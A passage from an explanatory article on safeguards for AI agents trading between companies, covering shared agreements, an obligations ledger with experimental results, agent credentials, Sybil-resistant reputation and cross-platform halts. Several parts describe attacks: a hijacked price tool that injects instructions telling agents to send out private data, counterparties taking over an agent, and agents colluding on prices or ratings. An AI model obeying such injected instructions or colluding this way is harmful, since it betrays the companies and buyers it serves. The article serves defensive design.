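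Finally, each company can test its agent against simulated counterparties. The retailer could build sellers on several different models and make some of them greedy, confused or hostile. The retailer can only guess how real sellers' agents work, so Reid and colleagues also recommend a test in which people take the place of the agent's model and try to break out of the agent's restrictions. If the testers fail, the restrictions should hold fairly well even when a counterparty has completely taken over the model.

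### What trading partners have to agree on

A shared agreement can include both written terms that bind the companies and software that checks the messages between their agents. For example, the terms would define "delivery date", and the software could reject any order without one.

Reid and colleagues also recommend that both agents restate the terms in a fixed format before they commit, which makes differences easier for a program or a person to spot. In the dispute over flame-retardant tents, the flame-retardant requirement disappeared when the tent maker's agent ordered from a workshop, so the rule would have to cover subcontracts too.

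A cooling-off period gives people time to cancel before an order becomes final. With two hours, the retailer's finance team could cancel the $18,000 order that its agent accepted after the limit had fallen to $10,000. But a buyer could abuse the rule by ordering from four suppliers, having them all hold stock, and then cancelling three of the orders. A cancellation fee would discourage this. Urgent freight may not leave time for a cooling-off period.

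Companies can test their agents together in a copy of the marketplace, using invented price limits so that the tests don't reveal the real ones. The tests could still reveal how an agent bargains, so suppliers may want a neutral operator to hold the transcripts. Several groups are developing such test environments, including the Scaling Trust programme at ARIA, a British government research agency.

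The companies should also agree to report incidents to each other and plan how they would respond to a leak. Public databases mostly record failures that are already public, so they leave out problems that companies discover internally. Rivals may share more when they face a common threat. In a 2025 trial run by Swift, the bank messaging network, 13 banks improved fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data.

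Some rules work only if every participant has to follow them. Sellers profit when their pricing agents keep prices high, so they have little reason to check for collusion voluntarily. Reid and colleagues suggest that the shared agreement require sellers to monitor their agents, while the marketplace looks for suspicious patterns across all of them. But a marketplace that takes a percentage of each sale may also gain from higher prices, so a competition regulator may need access to the same data.

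### A shared ledger of obligations

Even a clear agreement may have to change when a road closes or a supplier loses capacity. *Collaboration Contracts for Cross-Organizational Industrial Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes software that keeps a shared record of what each company owes as the agreement changes.

Suppose the tent maker owes the retailer 100 tents, a haulier must transport them, and the retailer must pay after inspecting them. A road closes, and the haulier's agent proposes a later delivery date without mentioning payment. If everyone accepts, the companies may then disagree about whether the old payment terms still apply.

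In the proposed system, the companies share a numbered version of the agreement and a ledger of obligations. Each entry records who owes what to whom, when and under what conditions, what evidence will show that the obligation was met, and what happens if it isn't. The retailer's payment enters the ledger as soon as the agreement takes effect, though it isn't due until after the inspection.

Anyone who proposes a change must assign one of five outcomes to every open obligation:

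- **carry:** it continues unchanged
- **discharge:** the company has done what it owed
- **excuse:** an agreed exception applies
- **breach:** the company has failed to do it
- **waive:** someone with the authority to release the company does so

If K is the set of open obligations in the ledger and M is the set that the proposal deals with, the software accepts the proposal only if

K ⊆ M

The software takes K from the ledger, so an agent can't remove an obligation by leaving it out of the proposal. The affected companies must then confirm the exact text, identified by its hash, and any later edit cancels their confirmations. If an agent writes "accept" in a conversation, nothing changes. The old version stays in force until the new one takes effect.

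Wang and colleagues tested these safeguards, which they call guards, by removing them. In each of five comparisons, agents attempted 100 simulated cases both with and without the guard. Half the cases contained a trap, such as an omitted obligation or evidence from a different deal. The table gives the number of runs, out of 50, that ended with the correct ledger.

| Guard removed | What it does | Trap cases: with guard / without | Ordinary cases: with guard / without |
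|---|---|---|---|
| Ledger scope | Takes the list of open obligations from the ledger, not from the proposal | 37 / 16 | 30 / 30 |
| Conditional obligations | Keeps obligations on the list before their conditions are met | 1 / 10 | 29 / 21 |
| All-or-nothing changes | Settles old obligations and adds new ones in a single step | 0 / 0 | 31 / 35 |
| Joint signatures | Requires every affected company to sign before the deal closes | 31 / 37 | 30 / 30 |
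| Several at once | Combines ledger scope, all-or-nothing changes and joint signatures with a check on the source of evidence | 30 / 41 | 31 / 35 |

Only the ledger-scope guard has clear support. It raised success in the trap cases from 32% to 74% and made no difference in ordinary ones. Agents with the guard for conditional obligations did worse on traps than agents without it, but the records don't show whether the guard blocked legitimate changes or whether agents without it took unsafe shortcuts. No run passed the traps for all-or-nothing changes, so that comparison can't be used to judge the guard's value. The remaining differences could be due to chance.

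Wang and colleagues examined 80 further runs in detail and found a more mundane obstacle in the 40 that tested conditional obligations. In all 40, the agents first asked the buyer to confirm a new freight charge, although most proposals said the money was owed to the haulier. The software rejected the mismatch, and the simulation did not issue a corrected confirmation. In the same audit, the ledger-scope guard made no difference in ten trap cases, with nine successes both with and without it. Ten cases are too few to overturn the main result, but they are a reason to repeat the experiment.

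The agents also struggled to use the system. Wang and colleagues compared it on 477 cases with a second implementation, assembled from separate modules with similar functions. Agents reached the correct result in 53 cases with the first and 54 with the second, about 11% each, and in many of these they were right to walk away. In more than nine out of ten runs, the agent never attempted the action the case was designed to test. The most common reason for a rejected action was a missing confirmation.

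Both experiments used a small open model, Qwen3.6-35B, and stronger models might do much better. The results still show that strict rules have a drawback, because each confirmation they require is another point where a legitimate deal can stall.

In a separate run, agents for a buyer, a supplier and a logistics company took a deal from negotiation to completion. They agreed on 75 units for 47,000 yuan, due at time 65 on the simulation's clock. The agreement took effect at time 64 and transport took two units of time, so the delivery was certain to be late. The software had checked that the deadline was in the future, but not whether the delivery could arrive by then.

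The first 20 units arrived late, and then the supplier lost capacity and the road closed. The agents agreed on another route, a 1,500 yuan freight charge and a new deadline, and the buyer waived the earlier delay. The ledger credited the 20 delivered units towards the new obligation, and the other 55 arrived on time. The run passed all 68 of the researchers' checks. But the researchers stopped developing the system after they saw a success, so the run shows that such a deal is possible, not how often it would work.

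The system can also help a company keep its figures private. In 200 simulated purchases, yes-or-no answers, such as whether a supplier could deliver at least 90 units, led agents to the right outcome as reliably as exact figures did. The simulation assumed the answers were honest.

The whole design relies on that assumption. Wang and colleagues trust the companies' identity systems and the sources that report deliveries and inspections. A stolen signing key or a bribed inspector could therefore put a false fact into the ledger with valid references. The researchers did not test prompt injection, collusion, attempts to overload the system, or agents that bypass the ledger and act on an ordinary message. A hostile supplier could stall a change by withholding its confirmation or repeatedly proposing invalid alternatives.

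Someone also has to run the ledger, which could be a shared database or a blockchain with restricted membership. The companies would have to agree on who operates it and who can see it. That effort may be worthwhile for a supplier that delivers every month, but probably not for a single order of tents.

### What needs public infrastructure

Companies that haven't dealt with each other before have no agreement to rely on. If the retailer's agent finds a new tent maker online, it needs a way to learn who is behind the tent maker's sales agent and how that company has treated other buyers. It may also need someone with the power to stop a failure that is spreading between platforms.

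#### A trusted issuer of credentials

The technical formats for agent credentials exist, but no issuer is trusted widely enough to make them useful between strangers. Reid and colleagues compare this gap to the one Let's Encrypt filled for websites. Let's Encrypt is a free, automated service that issues the certificates browsers use to set up encrypted connections, and it helped make encryption nearly universal on the web.

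An issuer that vouched for what an agent is or is allowed to do would need much more evidence than Let's Encrypt does. Let's Encrypt only has to check that an applicant controls a domain name, which software can do in seconds. It doesn't check whether the site's owner is honest or has authority to sign contracts. Even the decentralised identity scheme in *AgentDID* (2026) needs qualified issuers to verify claims such as an agent's compliance with data protection rules.

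*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) suggests starting with the existing certificates. A company would give each agent its own certificate and its own address under the company's domain. A retailer that already knew the tent maker's domain could then confirm that it had reached the right agent, but it couldn't confirm what that agent was allowed to agree to.

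A group of companies could also do without a single issuer. In the design by Nguyen and Husain, eight organisations recognised each other's certificate authorities, and each authority could vouch only for its own organisation's agents. In their simulation, the system stopped 56% of attacks with stolen or forged certificates without this check and 100% with it. The arrangement works only among members, though, and somebody has to decide who may join.

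*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes that agents do business through a new kind of legal entity, listed in a registry that the state or an appointed authority would vouch for. A bank could then check an agent's credential much as a browser checks a website's certificate. The Non-Human Identity Management Group's survey *AI Identity* (2026) calls for an authoritative registry and a named owner for every credential. The proposed system would provide both, but the registry does not exist yet.

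Current efforts each cover part of the problem. The FIDO Alliance is working on how agents authenticate and pay, the AIMS draft proposes a way to combine existing identity standards, and card networks recognise agents that make purchases. None provides a general issuer for companies that have never dealt with each other. Reid and colleagues think a standards body with government funding may be best placed to organise one, but found that no such body had taken on the job by August 2026.

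#### Reputation that resists fake identities

A credential can show who a seller is, but not whether the tents it sells are waterproof. Buyers could share ratings, as they do in online shops, but a seller could pose as many satisfied customers, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. One person could run many accounts on Moltbook in the same way.

Suppose 20 real buyers give a seller an average of 2 stars out of 5, and the seller adds 180 fake buyers who each give 5:

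(20 × 2 + 180 × 5) / 200 = 4.7 stars

If the system could tell that one principal controlled all 180 and counted them as a single buyer, the rating would be:

(20 × 2 + 1 × 5) / 21 ≈ 2.1 stars

The rating system therefore depends on the identity system. Linking each agent to a principal helps only if principals are hard to fake, and a determined fraudster may be able to register several companies. Limiting each person to one root credential would be stricter, but Reid and colleagues note that the usual checks, such as identity documents or phone numbers, are hard to scale. Accepting ratings only after a paid order would at least make each fake rating cost money.

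Language models add another bias when they summarise ratings, because they tend to give praise more weight than criticism. Reid and colleagues conclude that a reputation system should reward people for reporting bad experiences and let outsiders audit its scores. They found no system in use that did both and also resisted fake identities.

Project NANDA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology is assembling a registry, run by many institutions, that would list agents along with records of their accuracy, timeliness and incidents. Those records would come from other agents' reports, so a group of agents could collude to improve or ruin an agent's score.

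#### A way to stop failures across platforms

Suppose an attacker takes over a price-comparison tool that agents on several marketplaces use, and makes it return instructions telling agents to send their private data elsewhere. One marketplace can block the tool, but agents on the others will keep using it. The tool's publisher could sign genuine releases so that agents can reject forged ones, and the registry that lists the tool could withdraw it. Neither step helps much if agents on other marketplaces don't check signatures or aren't told about the withdrawal.

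Agents can also cause trouble across platforms without being attacked. If one insurer cuts its price slightly, thousands of shopping agents may switch to it at once. The insurer then raises its price, and the agents all move to the next insurer. Stock markets have had similar problems with trading programs, which contributed to the 2010 "flash crash" that temporarily erased about $1 trillion from the value of US shares. Stock exchanges now pause trading when prices fall too fast, and a single marketplace could do the same for agents.

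A halt across several marketplaces is harder because nobody has the authority to order it. The platforms would need to agree on what triggers a halt, who can call one and how to restart. They would also need legal protection, since a false alarm could cost sellers a day's revenue. Platforms could send the warning using the OpenID Foundation's standards, and computer emergency response teams already coordinate companies' responses to conventional cyberattacks. But Reid and colleagues found that no standards body had brought the platforms together to plan a joint halt.

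### Who would control the shared systems?

Shared rules give power to whoever runs them. A marketplace that decides which agents may trade can exclude competitors as well as fraudsters. Amazon blocks other companies' shopping agents from its shop, and an outsider can't easily tell how much of that is for security and how much is for commercial interest. Reid and colleagues don't resolve this problem, because they leave market failures out of their study and treat a platform that deploys its own agents as just another participant.

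This power would be reduced if an independent issuer confirmed who an agent acts for and each marketplace then used published rules to decide whether to admit it. A seller that one marketplace rejected could take its credential to another. Basing identity on domain names would avoid the need for a new central issuer, but domain registrars would have some of the same power.

Agents that people run on their own computers are especially at risk of being excluded. Commercial platforms can issue credentials to the agents they host, but they have no commercial reason to vouch for anyone else's. If large retailers accepted only agents from a few well-known vendors, a small tent maker running open-source software on its own server would lose their business even if it was honest. Credentials tied to the company instead of its software vendor would let it compete. Retailers could also accept small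 orders from agents without credentials and use caps to limit their losses.

Incompatible standards could divide the market even if no one intends it. Agents built with Microsoft's, Amazon's and Google's tools may each support a different way of proving identity, and no institution is clearly responsible for making these methods work together. A marketplace could accept several formats, but it would still have to decide what the permissions in each one mean.

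Reid and colleagues argue for building shared systems early, because adding them will be far harder once many agents depend on other arrangements. But dealings between strangers' agents are still rare, and a standard written now could fail to fit the kind of trade that develops. A basic way to identify the company behind an agent seems useful in almost any future market. A universal reputation score is riskier to settle on early, because nobody yet knows which behaviour it should measure.

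Agents could also take over the registries that companies rely on to check them. They already write many of the tools that other agents use. Reid and colleagues cite UK AI Security Institute research in which the share of tools on MCP servers with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. Human reviewers will struggle to keep up with the volume, even though the tools may work well. Reputation can also reinforce itself, because agents with high scores attract more business and therefore more ratings, even if a newcomer would do the job better.

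A registry's operators can limit how much any one principal contributes to a score, give older ratings less weight, and let companies challenge entries. They also need the power to reset scores after an attack, which makes them a target for bribery and pressure. A retailer can protect itself by consulting more than one registry and keeping its own spending caps, whatever a seller's score.
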